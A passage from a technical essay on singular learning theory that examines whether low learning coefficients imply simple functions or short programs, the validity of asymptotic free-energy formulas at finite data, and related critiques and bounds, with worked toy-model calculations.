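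The result has two limits that matter for premise 3. First, the constant C can depend on the size of the large network, because the chosen region requires thousands of spare weights to have particular signs and the prior may give such a region very little probability. The bound is therefore most informative when n is large enough for the logarithmic term to dominate. Second, the theorem shows only that if a small network can compute the target, a Bayesian learner with a large network incurs a low complexity penalty. An upper bound does not imply the converse, that a solution with a low learning coefficient must contain a small network. The proved direction is useful for explaining generalisation, but inferring an algorithm from a measured λ requires the converse.

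## Whether a low learning coefficient means a simple function or a short program

Singular learning theory does not show in general that a low learning coefficient means a simple function. The coefficient depends on the parameter-function map, and some maps give a complicated function a lower coefficient than a simple one. Skalse raised this objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (19 November 2023). Watanabe's theorems hold for those maps too, so in Skalse's view they cannot explain why networks prefer simple functions.

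### Skalse's polynomial model

The post illustrates the objection with a model that has fifteen weights and computes polynomials of degree four:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The training set has one example, the input 1 with the output 1. Infinitely many of the model's functions fit it, including 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴. Skalse argues that a good learner should guess the constant function 1, the simplest of these. According to the post, x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, because the weights around it can move in more directions without changing the function. A Bayesian learner with this model would then favour complicated functions and generalise worse than plain polynomial regression.

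The learning coefficients do not follow that pattern. To calculate them, we assume the inputs take at least five different values. Two different polynomials of degree at most four cannot agree at five points, so the error is zero only when all five of the polynomial's coefficients are right. Up to constant factors, which affect neither λ nor m, K is then the sum of the squared errors in these five coefficients. No weight appears in more than one of them, so we can calculate each one's contribution separately and add the results.

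The constant term, for example, is a product of five weights. If its target value is 1, all five weights are nonzero at every solution, and a small change in any of them changes the product to first order. The error behaves like u² in one direction and is flat in the other four, so the contribution to λ is 1/2. If the target value is 0, the error is θ₁₁²θ₁₂²θ₁₃²θ₁₄²θ₁₅². The rule for products of powers gives 1/2 for each weight and takes the smallest value, so the contribution is again 1/2, but the multiplicity m is higher because all five values are equal. In general, a product of j weights contributes 1/2 to λ whatever its target, and a target of zero adds j − 1 to m.

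| Target function | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5/2 | 11 |
| 1 | 5/2 | 7 |
| x | 5/2 | 8 |
| x² | 5/2 | 9 |
| x³ | 5/2 | 10 |
| x⁴ | 5/2 | 11 |
| 1 + x + x² + x³ + x⁴ | 5/2 | 1 |

Every target has λ = 5/2, the same learning coefficient as ordinary regression with five coefficients, because fixing each regression coefficient removes one dimension from the parameter space. If five weights must multiply to 0, one of them is zero and the other four are free. If they must multiply to 1, four are free and together determine the fifth. Where several weights are zero, several sheets of solutions cross, and many single weights can change without changing the function. This crossing raises m but does not change λ.

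As Skalse says, the model favours x⁴ over 1, but it does so through the multiplicity m. A million examples allow a precision of roughly 0.001 in each coefficient. With a uniform prior between −2 and 2 on every weight, the weights that give a polynomial with all its coefficients within 0.001 of the target's have about 120 times as much prior probability for x⁴ as for 1. At a million examples, the (m − 1) log log n term alone would give a factor of about 36,000, but the constants that the formula omits cancel most of that.

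With the single training example in the post, λ is the same for every solution. At x = 1 only the sum of the coefficients matters, and raising θ₁ always raises this sum to first order. Near any solution, the error therefore grows as the square of the distance from the set of solutions, so every exact fit has λ = 1/2 and m = 1. The learner still gives the neighbourhood of x⁴ about 120 times the probability of the neighbourhood of 1, because both fit the example and the prior already had that ratio. Skalse is right about this learner's bias, but the learning coefficient doesn't cause it.

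The first published version of the model had the products in the reverse order, with one weight for the constant term and five for x⁴. Skalse swapped them after a commenter pointed out that this version favoured the constant.

### A model in which λ favours the more complicated function

The logical point survives in a much smaller model, which has a single weight v:

f(x) = (1 − v³)x².

Suppose a model with one parameter v computes (1 − v³)x². If the true function is x², the model matches it at v = 0. Near there the output is off by v³x², so the mean squared error is proportional to v⁶ and the learning coefficient λ is 1/6. If the true function is zero, the model matches it at v = 1. Near there 1 − v³ is about 3(1 − v), so the mean squared error is proportional to (1 − v)² and λ is 1/2. The zero function is simpler than x² by any ordinary standard, but its learning coefficient is three times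 as large.

If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the weights with an error below one millionth fill an interval of length 0.19 when the truth is x² and 0.0005 when it is zero. By the λ/n law, the expected excess loss after 1,000 examples is 0.00017 nats if the truth is x² and 0.0005 nats if it is zero, so this learner needs fewer examples to learn the more complicated function.

In the model (1 − v³)x², exactly one value of the weight v gives each function, since 1 − v³ takes every real value exactly once. The model v·x² computes the same set of functions, and the learning coefficient λ is 1/2 for all of them. The model v³x² also computes the same functions, but there λ is 1/6 for the zero function and 1/2 for x². Changing how a model is parametrized can therefore raise or lower a function's learning coefficient, even when the function, the data and the set of alternatives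 stay the same.

The same construction can give a low learning coefficient to a function that, unlike x², takes a long program to describe. Suppose a polynomial has 300 coefficients, each equal to a fixed random bit plus the cube of its own weight, and the inputs take at least 300 values. The polynomial whose coefficients are the random bits then has λ = 300/6 = 50. For the zero polynomial, each random bit that is 0 contributes 1/6 to λ and each that is 1 contributes 1/2. If half the bits are 1, λ = 25 + 75 = 100. The random polynomial takes about 300 bits to describe and the zero polynomial only a handful, yet the random polynomial's learning coefficient is half as large.

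### Replies from Murfet and others

In the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet accepted that a model of this kind could exist but disputed the standard of simplicity. Murfet described Kolmogorov complexity as an absolute measure, the information needed to specify a machine from scratch, and the learning coefficient as a relative one, the information needed to make an almost correct parameter setting slightly more correct within a given model.

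This matches Lau and colleagues' reading of λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve a small error. Murfet added that one can imagine a learning machine in which refinement takes fewer bits near x² than near the zero function. The one-weight model above is an example, since halving a small error takes a sixth of a bit near x² and half a bit near the zero function.

Skalse replied that this was the point of the example. If λ measures how much information refinement takes within a model, we can't use it to identify, by any standard outside the model, which functions a learner will favour. Skalse called it a "type error" to describe a function as having a low learning coefficient, because the same function can have a high one in another architecture.

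Another commenter asked why this should count against the theory. They argued that if trained networks turned out to learn functions with a low λ rather than functions with short programs, the theory would be the better guide to networks. Skalse answered that an explanation of generalisation has to connect the bias of networks with the kind of simplicity that real problems have. This is a fair demand on anyone who uses the theory to explain generalisation, but it has less force against someone who uses λ only to predict which of several solutions a given network will reach, because the relevant coefficient is then the one within that network.

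By the end of the exchange, Skalse could find no technical disagreement with Murfet. Skalse said that Murfet's harder question, why neural networks in particular generalise well, captured the criticism better than the post had.

One step in Skalse's written argument fails. The post concludes that singular learning theory cannot explain generalisation, on the grounds that it abstracts away from the prior and the parameter-function map. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that the learning coefficient depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map. The calculations above support his objection, since each starts from the map. However, a narrower version of Skalse's claim is correct. The theorems don't determine which functions have a low λ in a particular architecture, so finding out requires studying that architecture, as Aoyagi did for deep linear networks.

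### Global symmetries and the choice of universal computer

Hoogland called the polynomial model pathological because its symmetries are global, shared by every parameter setting, rather than local to particular settings. The calculation supports this diagnosis, since the global symmetries lower λ from 15/2 to 5/2 for every target and so can't favour one function over another.

This reply does not apply to the one-weight model, which has no symmetries. The model is degenerate only at v = 0, and that degeneracy favours the more complicated function. Hoogland's further claim, that simpler functions have more local degeneracies, must therefore be about neural networks and not singular models in general. Skalse replied that whether the claim holds in general depends entirely on how one parameterises the functions.

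Hoogland also pointed out that Kolmogorov complexity has the same weakness, because the length of the shortest program depends on the universal computer that runs it. Researchers accept this because any two universal computers can simulate each other, so the shortest program lengths differ by at most the length of the simulating program, whatever the object. Hoogland compared choosing a model class to choosing a universal computer. On this view, redesigning the model can shift all the learning coefficients, and only their relative values are interesting.

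The random-bits model is like a universal computer with a 300-bit string built into it, which can print that string from a very short program. In both cases, the machine's description already contains the complicated object. The map of an ordinary neural network takes only a few lines of code, which leaves little room for hidden strings. However, (1 − v³)x² is also short to write, so a short description of the map does not guarantee that λ ranks functions in order of simplicity.

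Hoogland then offered a "wild conjecture", a counterpart for learning coefficients of the result about universal computers. He proposed that for any two model classes and any true distribution, some increasing transformation keeps the two coefficients within constant bounds. Skalse correctly objected that this holds trivially, because the coefficients in each model have a maximum and a minimum. A result that holds up to a constant is informative about program lengths because programs can be arbitrarily long. But in a model with d weights, λ is normally at most d/2, so a large enough constant covers every case. Hoogland suggested tightening the conjecture by letting the transformation range over all real numbers, but the thread ended without a precise statement.

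The conjecture was based on an analogy with physics, where very different materials behave alike near a critical point and only their symmetries determine how. If neural networks are similar, most details of the parameter-function map would not matter. Skalse replied that some details clearly do matter, because fully connected and convolutional networks generalise differently, as do recurrent networks and transformers, and the difference between them lies in the map. Hoogland agreed that one has to understand the map, since it determines the symmetries, but expected the geometry of the loss to be a more productive way to study it.

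### Program length as an upper limit on λ

The discussion so far concerns functions, but premise 3 is about algorithms, for which the natural comparison is between the learning coefficient and program length. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) makes this comparison exact by building a singular model whose parameters are programs.

Their programs are Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write one symbol at a time on a tape. A table of rules, which is the program's code, controls the machine. For each pair of current state and symbol being read, a rule gives the symbol to write, the next state, and whether to move left, right or stay. A universal Turing machine reads another machine's table from a separate tape and simulates that machine.

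Codes are discrete, so a program has no neighbourhood whose volume one could measure. Clift and colleagues therefore replaced every entry in the table with a probability distribution over possible entries. Each time the universal machine consults an entry, it draws a new one at random from that distribution. An ordinary program is the special case in which every distribution puts all its weight on one entry. The learner receives inputs and the final state an unknown machine reaches on each after a fixed number of steps, and uses them to update a prior over these noisy codes.

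For a task that some machine solves exactly, Clift and colleagues proved that

λ ≤ ½(M + N)·c,

where M is the number of states available, N is the number of symbols available, and c measures the size of the smallest program that solves the task. To get c, multiply the number of states that a program uses by the number of symbols it uses, and take the smallest product among all the programs that work. Clift and colleagues call c the Kolmogorov complexity of the task relative to their universal machine.

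The bound follows from counting parameters. A program that uses three states and four symbols has 12 active rules. In a model with 20 states and 10 symbols, each rule has 30 free parameters: 9 for the distribution over symbols, 19 for the next state and 2 for the movement. The program never uses the other rules, so their parameters can vary freely without changing the output. At most 12 × 30 = 360 parameters matter, and each adds at most 1/2 to λ, so λ ≤ 180. The full model has 6,000 parameters, and a regular model of that size would have λ = 3,000.

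The theorem implies that a task with a short program has a low λ, but a low λ does not imply a short program. Nagayasu and Watanabe's bound for ReLU networks also holds in only one direction.

One of their test problems shows how loose the theorem's upper limit on λ can be. The machine must accept a string of As and Bs if it contains an A, and reject it otherwise. It has two states, "accept" and "reject", and three symbols, including the blank. This makes 30 parameters, so a regular model would have λ = 15. Any solution needs both states and both letters, so c is at least 4 and the theorem can't give a limit below 10. But Clift and colleagues exhibit a 14-dimensional family of solutions, which shows that λ is at most (30 − 14)/2 = 8. Their estimates from sampling the posterior ranged from 3.2 to 8.1, depending on string length and the sampler's temperature. The standard deviations ran from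 1.0 to 3.5, and they call the estimates rough, but nearly all are below 8.

The gap exists because program length is the number of rules a program uses, while λ also depends on how the program uses them. Two programs with the same number of active rules can differ in how much damage an error in each rule would do.

### Programs that correct their own errors

On the same noisy machines, a longer program can have a lower learning coefficient than a shorter one. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) relates the geometry around a program to the errors the program can tolerate while it runs. The argument is easiest to follow for one symbol of the code, with one possible misreading, in a program that gives the right output on every input.

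1. Let the universal machine misread the symbol with a small probability ε each time it consults it. The readings are independent, so the chance of exactly b misreadings in a run is proportional to ε^b when ε is small.
2. Suppose that the program still gives the right output whenever at most s readings go wrong. A wrong output then requires at least s + 1 misreadings, and its probability is at most a constant times ε^(s+1).
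3. The error K behaves like the square of the probability of a wrong output, so K is at most a constant times ε^(2s+2).
4. Every ε up to roughly t^(1/(2s+2)) therefore keeps K below a small tolerance t. By the volume law, the symbol adds at most 1/(2s + 2) to λ.

An unprotected symbol (s = 0) adds at most 1/2 to the learning coefficient, like an ordinary parameter. A symbol protected against one error adds at most 1/4, and one protected against two adds at most 1/6. An earlier version of Murfet's argument, from 2024, gave a weaker limit of 1/(s + 2), which is 1/3 for protection against one error.

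A program can reduce its errors by doing a calculation three times and taking a majority vote. If each attempt reads the symbol once and ε is 1%, the program fails 1% of the time without voting and about 0.03% of the time with voting. To keep the failure rate below 0.1%, ε must be below 0.1% without voting, but only below about 1.8% with voting. A larger range of codes around the voting program therefore gives nearly perfect behaviour, and a learning coefficient measures this kind of range.

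The third step depends on a modelling choice. Murfet and Troiani mix a little random coin-flipping into both the true distribution and the model, so that no output has a probability of exactly zero. The divergence between two nearby distributions is then proportional to the square of the difference between them. Without the mixing, K would be proportional to the failure probability, and the exponent in step 4 would double for both protected and unprotected symbols, so protected symbols would still have the smaller exponent.

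For a whole program, Murfet and Troiani consider errors confined to a chosen set of d′ parameters. If the program gives the right output despite any C errors among them, the learning coefficient of the model restricted to those parameters is at most d′/(2(C + 1)). They caution that this bound applies only to the restricted model, not to the learning coefficient when every entry can go wrong. The voting rules are part of the code, so the machine can misread those too, and an error in the last step can't be corrected because no step follows it.

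The same counting gives a cruder upper bound on λ for the full model. A wrong output requires either more than C errors among the protected parameters or at least one error elsewhere, so λ is at most d′/(2(C + 1)) plus 1/2 for each unprotected parameter that matters. Suppose a short program has 40 parameters that matter, each with an independent effect on the output, so that λ = 20. A longer program computes the same function using a vote, which protects these 40 parameters against a single error but adds 15 unprotected parameters for the voting rules. The longer program has λ ≤ 40/4 + 15/2 = 17.5. With a million examples, the posterior would favour it by a factor of at least 10¹⁵, ignoring constants.

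A Bayesian learner over noisy programs can therefore prefer a longer program to a shorter one that computes the same function, provided that both finish in the allotted number of steps. The extra running time hardly counts against the longer program, because reading an entry more often multiplies the chance of a misreading by a constant, and constants don't affect λ. A measure that favors doing everything three times is closer to robustness than to what people usually mean by simplicity. Robustness may be a good property in a solution, but it isn't a reason to prefer one under Occam's razor.

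### How much of a program's structure the geometry reflects

Murfet and Troiani also analyze the machine that looks for an A, run for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. Of the 30 possible errors in a single entry, 24 never change the output on their own. These 24 form a protected set, so the restricted coefficient is at most 24/4 = 6, compared with 12 for a regular model of that size. Some pairs of these errors do cause a wrong answer.

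The other six errors change the output, but their effects overlap, and the error K curves upward in only four of the 30 directions. One of these corresponds to the rule that keeps the machine in the "accept" state when it reads an A. An error there turns a correct acceptance into a rejection, so one would expect strong curvature. In two other directions, a change in one rule compensates to second order for a change in another.

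This is evidence that the geometry around a program reflects how the program works. Murfet and Troiani go further and argue that the posterior can distinguish between two algorithms that compute the same function. The error-correction result best supports this. Their comparison of two machines for the A-detection task is less useful, because they vary only one entry and both machines have a restricted coefficient of 1/2.

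The geometry also depends on the universal machine, as Hoogland's analogy suggests. Murfet and Troiani describe a universal machine that recognises part of a program and looks up the answer in a stored table instead of running that part. Errors in the skipped part then have no effect, so its internal structure no longer affects the geometry. Murfet and Troiani say it is probably unreasonable to expect a program to have a single geometry independent of the machine. Some features might survive a change of universal machine, as Kolmogorov complexity does up to a constant, but they know of no theory that shows this and find it unclear what such a theory could claim.

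No one has shown that training a neural network rewards error correction as Bayesian learning over noisy programs does. Murfet has suggested looking for evidence in the backup heads of transformers, which take over a task when a researcher disables the component that normally performs it.

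## The large-sample limit and learning from finite data

The second premise of the argument is that, with realistic amounts of data, the posterior favours solutions with a low learning coefficient. Watanabe's theorems do not show this for any particular amount of data, because they hold the model fixed and let the number of examples n go to infinity. Skalse objects that generalisation is only puzzling when data are scarce. Another objection is that the constant term of the free energy, which the asymptotic formula does not specify, can outweigh λ log n at any n that occurs in practice. Dmitry Vaintrob, who has studied learning-coefficient estimates in networks that learn modular addition, argues that the formula can be very inaccurate for networks with many weights, and that the minima of real networks are only nearly singular.

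### Scarce data

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse compares two models with ten times as many parameters as examples. A polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points has about 450,000 degrees of freedom left over, and one would expect it to predict new points badly. A neural network with 500,000 weights generalises well after training on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, and adding weights usually helps. One commenter replied that polynomial regression can also improve as one adds terms beyond an exact fit, so the contrast is less sharp than Skalse makes it.

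With unlimited data, both models would do well. Skalse cites a standard theorem about learners that choose a function with the lowest training error from some class. The theorem uses the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Once the number of examples reaches the order of the VC dimension divided by ε², the learner's error is very probably within ε of the best in the class, whatever distribution the data come from. For a VC dimension of a million and an ε of 0.05, that means about 400 million examples, ignoring constant factors. Networks generalise from far fewer, and Skalse wants to know why.

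This objection underrates the λ/n law, which gives an average error for a particular model and task, whereas the classical guarantee covers the worst case over all distributions. Forré made this comparison in reply to Skalse and found the result very satisfying on its own terms, but granted that most people who ask about deep learning want to know about finite samples and gradient descent. Suppose a network with a million weights has λ = 500 on some task. At 100,000 examples, the λ/n law gives an excess loss of 0.005 nats, while the classical theorem gives no useful guarantee. The 0.005 estimate is reliable only if the asymptotic formula is accurate at 100,000 examples.

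### When the constant outweighs the logarithm

A model with one weight shows how the formula can be misleading. Suppose the model has a uniform prior and two perfect solutions, A and B, that are far apart, and w is the distance from the nearer solution. Near A the error is K = (w/0.01)⁶, so λ = 1/6. Near B it is K = w², so λ = 1/2. The factor 0.01 makes A a narrow basin with a very flat floor, but it affects only the constant in the volume law, not λ.

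The error is below ε on an interval of width 0.02·ε^(1/6) around A and 2·ε^(1/2) around B. At ε = 10⁻³ the interval around B is ten times as wide as the one around A, and at ε = 10⁻⁶ their widths are equal. If we ignore the noise in the training sample, the posterior odds are the ratio of the integrals of exp(−nK) over the two basins.

| Examples n | Width of A at error 1/n | Width of B at error 1/n | Posterior odds | Odds from λ log n alone |
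|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0063 | 0.063 | 9.6 to 1 for B | 10 to 1 for A |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | about even | 100 to 1 for A |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.00063 | 0.000063 | 10 to 1 for A | 1,000 to 1 for A |

A overtakes B at about 870,000 examples. If A were a tenth as wide, it would need a thousand times as many examples to overtake B. At a thousand examples, predicting from λ alone would give the wrong solution with some confidence.

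In the discussion under Skalse's post, Murfet replied that λ was never meant to describe total volume. The prior volume of a region contributes only to the constant term, whereas λ measures how much more information it takes to refine an almost correct parameter setting. Murfet called the claim that large regions come to dominate the posterior "both false and uninteresting". Skalse answered that he had also thought of λ as a local quantity.

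Murfet is right about the theory. In the two-basin model, each doubling of the data adds 0.12 nats to the free energy of A and 0.35 to that of B, regardless of how wide the basins are. The increase in free energy per added example is also the right quantity for test error, because the constant term cancels in the derivation of the λ/n law. But premise 2 is about which solution holds most of the posterior, and that depends on total free energy. At a thousand examples, B still has over 90% of the posterior, even though its free energy grows about three times as fast as A's with each doubling.

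Murfet and Troiani make a similar concession about their noisy programs, where they expect the lower-order terms to play a significant role. They describe the learning coefficient as only a starting point for the theory.

### A test at a few hundred examples

Murfet thinks the validity of the asymptotic formula is an empirical question, "not something that is settled at the blackboard". The main evidence he offered Skalse was an experiment from *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, which Chen, Lau and colleagues ran on a network small enough for exact calculation.

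The network's task is to compress six numbers into two and then reconstruct all six. In each example, one of the six numbers is a random value between 0 and 1 and the others are zero. The network has 18 weights: a 2-by-6 matrix W and six biases b. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one input feature. Storing six features in two dimensions is an example of superposition, which means representing more features than the network has dimensions. In many of the solutions, the tips of the arrows form the corners of a regular polygon. The hexagon uses all six arrows, while the pentagon uses five and the sixth feature is not represented.

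The hexagon has the lower loss, 0.0482 against 0.0687. The pentagon has the lower learning coefficient, 7 against 8.5, because the ignored feature's arrow and bias can move without affecting the output, and each of these three free parameters lowers λ by 1/2. The researchers also estimated a constant term. The hexagon's weights are larger, so the standard normal prior gives it a lower density, which adds 2.75 nats to its free energy relative to the pentagon's. The two free energies are equal when

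0.02055·n = 1.5·ln n + 2.75,

which gives n ≈ 601.

The team then sampled the posterior directly. For each sample size they generated ten datasets, ran six Markov chains on each, and kept 3,000 parameter settings, which they sorted by the number of corners in the polygon. The posterior moved from mostly pentagons to mostly hexagons between 600 and 700 examples.

Removing terms from the equation shows how much of this success is due to λ. Without the constant, the predicted crossing is at about 445 examples. If the two solutions had the same learning coefficient, as the Bayesian information criterion assumes for models of equal size, the constant alone would put it at 134. The difference in λ therefore accounts for most of the predicted value, but the prediction misses the observed range if either the difference or the constant is left out.

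The estimate of the constant is the weakest part of the calculation. The researchers say the constant and lower-order terms are not well understood, and they assume that the prior density makes the largest contribution. An error of one nat in this term would move the predicted crossing by about 55 examples. They warn against reading much into the agreement below 400 examples, where their sorting of the samples becomes unreliable. The experiment is good evidence that the formula can work at modest n for a model with more than thirty examples per weight, but large networks often have more weights than examples. Murfet said that the formula had pleasantly surprised him at low n, and that its usefulness for larger models, at the dataset sizes of language models, remained an open question.

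### Crossing valleys and losses with kinks

Skalse also disputes the popular view of singular learning that the posterior concentrates at the few points where valleys of perfect solutions cross. If this were true, we could learn how a network may generalise by studying a finite list of points. Skalse's counterexample has two valleys that cross in a plane, as in the loss min(|x|, |y|), which has a sharp crease along each axis.

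On the square from −1 to 1, the points where both x and y are within 0.1 of zero make up 1% of the area. For small ε, they contain about 10% of the parameters with error below ε, and this share does not grow as ε shrinks. A random walk biased toward low loss would therefore visit the region around the crossing more often than any other region of the same size, but would spend most of its time elsewhere in the valleys.

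The smooth version K = x²y² behaves differently in the limit. At ε = 10⁻⁶ the same neighbourhood holds 42% of the near-perfect parameters, and at 10⁻¹² it holds 69%. Its share reaches 90% only at about 10⁻³⁹, which would take far more data than anyone could collect. The growth is slow because λ is 1/2 both at the crossing and along the valleys. Only the multiplicity differs, 2 at the crossing and 1 along the valleys, so the crossing's advantage grows only like log(1/ε). Skalse's doubt about the picture is therefore also justified for this smooth loss at any realistic n.

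Other crossings have a larger advantage. If three valleys meet, as in K = x²y²(x − y)², then λ is 1/3 at the crossing and 1/2 elsewhere in the valleys. At a million examples, this favours the crossing by a factor of about 10, ignoring constants. With a creased loss such as min(|x|, |y|, |x − y|), the crossing has no such advantage.

Analyticity, which rules out creases, is still a standard assumption. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) lists it among the conditions for the asymptotic formula. ReLU networks violate it, but a ReLU loss need not look like Skalse's example. If the true function is zero, a single unit that computes a·max(0, bx) on positive inputs fits it perfectly for every negative b. Half the parameter plane then has no error, so λ = 0. An analytic model can reach that value only if its error is zero everywhere. In this case the kink makes the simple function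 more degenerate.

Skalse does not regard the kinks as a serious problem by themselves, because smooth functions can approximate ReLU units closely. The problem arises when this approximation is combined with infinite data, because a smoothed network resembles the original only down to some level of error, while the theorems describe what happens as the error goes to zero. Some results avoid smoothing, such as those for ReLU networks in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* and Nagayasu and Watanabe's free energy bound.

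### High-dimensional networks and nearly singular minima

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob accepts that the theory becomes exact for any fixed network once the number of samples n is large enough, but objects that the required n may grow exponentially in some power of the number of weights.

The two-basin model suggests why. If one solution's learning coefficient is lower by Δλ but its constant term is higher by Δc, it overtakes the other at n = e^(Δc/Δλ). In a large network, one basin can be slightly narrower than the other in very many directions, so Δc can grow with the number of weights. If Δc is 0.01 nats per weight and Δλ = 5, then with 10,000 weights Δc is 100 nats and the solution overtakes the other at about 485 million examples. With 100,000 weights, it does so at about 7 × 10⁸⁶ examples.

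Vaintrob also argues that most singularities disappear under small changes to the loss. Take K = w⁶ + 10⁻⁸w², a flat minimum with a tiny quadratic term. Strictly, λ = 1/2, as in a regular model, because the quadratic term is larger when |w| is below 0.01. But K is less than 2 × 10⁻¹² in that range, so a learner with fewer than about a trillion examples would behave as if λ were 1/6. Real data are unlikely to match any network exactly, so Vaintrob expects a real network to look almost regular in the large-sample limit.

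Exact symmetries do survive such changes. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, notes that λ is below d/2 whenever the set of optimal parameters has positive dimension, and the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units guarantees this on any data. The reduction is small, though. A ReLU network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 79,510 parameters, and its 100 rescaling directions lower λ from 39,755 to 39,705. Vaintrob also describes such corrections as small compared with the effects researchers measure.

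Two cases support the claim that the theory fails for Bayesian learners in practice. One is modular addition, trained with squared error. Vaintrob cites an analysis that uses mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces the interactions of many neurons with their average effect. In this analysis, each neuron's incoming weights are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and the network's output is nearly correct because the errors of many neurons average out. To first order, the free energy comes from the spread of these weights, with no contribution from a basin around one singular point. Its leading coefficient is given by a numerical integral and need not be rational, whereas a learning coefficient must be. The description holds as long as n is less than exponential in the number of neurons, and experiments with Langevin sampling agree with it.

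The other case is a learner that approximates a weight matrix by the product of two thinner ones. The singular values of the matrix, which measure the strength of its independent patterns, determine the exact Bayesian answer. The asymptotic formula applies if some singular values are exactly zero and n is much larger than the inverse square of the smallest nonzero one. In trained networks, most singular values instead follow a power law, i^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. For example, if α = 0.4 and there are 1,000 singular values, in units where a learner can distinguish a value above 1/√n from zero using n examples, then it can detect about 55 patterns with 25 examples and about 316 with 100. No gap ever separates the detectable patterns from the rest. The effective complexity keeps growing with n, whereas λ in the formula is constant.

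Vaintrob considers the matrix case particularly damning, but the post leaves out much of the mathematics and does not compare the two predictions numerically. A linear matrix problem is also only a rough model of training a network. Vaintrob concedes that worst-case errors often do not occur and that some interesting systems probably do meet the theory's assumptions, and concludes only that nobody should take this for granted.

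### Measuring the exponent at a finite error

Defenders of the theory can answer the point about nearly singular minima by measuring λ at the level of error that matters. The rate at which a region's volume shrinks as ε falls past a given value gives an effective exponent there. For K = w⁶ + 10⁻⁸w², this exponent is 1/6 for errors well above 10⁻¹² and 1/2 for errors well below it. The LLC estimator already works this way, because its random walk explores errors of about λ/(nβ), where β is the factor that flattens the landscape, and so it returns the exponent at that level of error.

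Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, develop this idea for models that predict sequences of text. They decompose the data distribution into modes, which are patterns of association between a context and what follows it, ordered by strength. They prove, under assumptions they call reasonable, that LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below a threshold. An estimate therefore describes a simplified distribution without the weak patterns. Raising β makes the estimates sensitive to weaker patterns. This insensitivity helps explain why researchers get stable estimates at parameters that are not exact minima of the true loss.

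If we accept this reply, the measured number is no longer the λ of Watanabe's theorem for the true distribution, so the theorem's conclusions do not automatically apply to it. Vaintrob does not object to such measurements, and praises several results from Timaeus, a research organisation that works on singular learning theory. Vaintrob says these results rest on standard links between information theory, thermodynamics and Bayesian learning. On this view, the estimator measures a heat capacity, which any Bayesian learner has, whether or not its minima are singular.

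A single estimate of the exponent also leaves out the constant term in the free energy. In the two-basin model at a thousand examples, the estimator would correctly return 1/6 at A and 1/2 at B, but ranking the solutions by these numbers would pick the wrong one. Measuring the exponent at every scale would solve this in principle, because the free energy is the sum of the exponents over all values of log n, starting from the prior. If the prior around each solution is uniform from −1 to 1, the free energy at n = 1 is already 4.7 nats at A and only 0.3 at B. From n = 1 to n = 1,000 it rises by 1.2 nats at A and 3.3 at B, so B still has the lower total, 3.6 nats against 5.8.

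### Theorems for finite samples

Several results avoid the large-sample limit. Murfet suggested that Skalse might prefer the work of Murfet's colleague Liam Hodgkinson on models with more parameters than data. Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues note in *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models* (2023) that existing model selection criteria, including those based on singular learning theory, rely on the large-data limit.

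In their setting, the parameters that fit the data perfectly form a surface. For example, if a model has two weights and its output on the only training input is their sum, then every point on the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 fits the target 1 exactly. These points all fit the data equally well, so only the prior separates them. A normal prior centred on zero favours (½, ½). To compare models, Hodgkinson and colleagues group the parameters by their outputs on the training inputs, which turns the prior over weights into a prior over outputs. The probability that the model assigns to the data is then an integral over outputs, with one dimension for each training output instead of one for each weight.

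The resulting criterion is the sum of four terms. The first grows as the best fit moves into regions that the prior makes improbable. The second measures sharpness, meaning how strongly the training outputs respond to changes in the weights. The third compares the curvature of the prior along the surface of perfect fits with its curvature overall, and the fourth corrects for the number of training outputs. The criterion has no per-parameter penalty and no λ log n term. In a test on 1,000 handwritten digits, the researchers increased the number of random features in a regression model well past the number of examples, and the criterion reproduced the fall in test error.

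This supports Skalse's view that the prior and the parameter-function map matter most when data are scarce. It does not replace singular learning theory, though, because the derivation assumes that, wherever the weights fit the data perfectly, small changes in them can adjust each training output independently. That assumption excludes many of the degenerate points that Watanabe studies. The derivation also takes the noise to zero and then concentrates the prior around its peak, instead of taking the amount of data to infinity. *A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion* (2023) uses the same techniques to derive a generalisation bound for a wide class of models and priors.

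Lucius Bushnaq has derived a finite-data bound for Bayesian learners, and a result from November 2026 brings the local learning coefficient into a bound for other learners. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, consider any trained parameter that lies within a distance δ of a perfect solution, whatever algorithm found it. With high probability, its true error exceeds its training error by at most

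96·√(2λLB/n) + Cδ² + η,

where λ is the local learning coefficient of the perfect solution, B is the largest possible loss nearby, L and C are constants that depend on the solution, and η is a margin that one can make small by taking n large. The bound holds at every n and does not assume a Bayesian learner. It fits earlier observations that, among trained networks, those with lower local coefficients tend to generalise better.

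The bound is weak, however. With L = B = 1 and λ = 100, its first term is 1.36 at a million examples, which exceeds the largest possible loss, and it falls to 0.1 only at about 184 million. The term Cδ² does not shrink with more data. The proof also makes little use of λ. Muta and Imaizumi first bound the error using the number of directions in which the loss curves upward, then replace that number with 2λ, which is never smaller. For K = w⁶, there are no such directions, but 2λ is 1/3. The finer degeneracy that λ captures and the count misses therefore makes this bound slightly worse.

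The theorem requires an analytic loss. In small networks with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, Muta and Imaizumi found that the number of large curvatures was roughly within 2λ, as their theory predicts. In ReLU networks of the same sizes, the results did not clearly support the prediction.

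## The rival explanation: a bias in the map from parameters to functions

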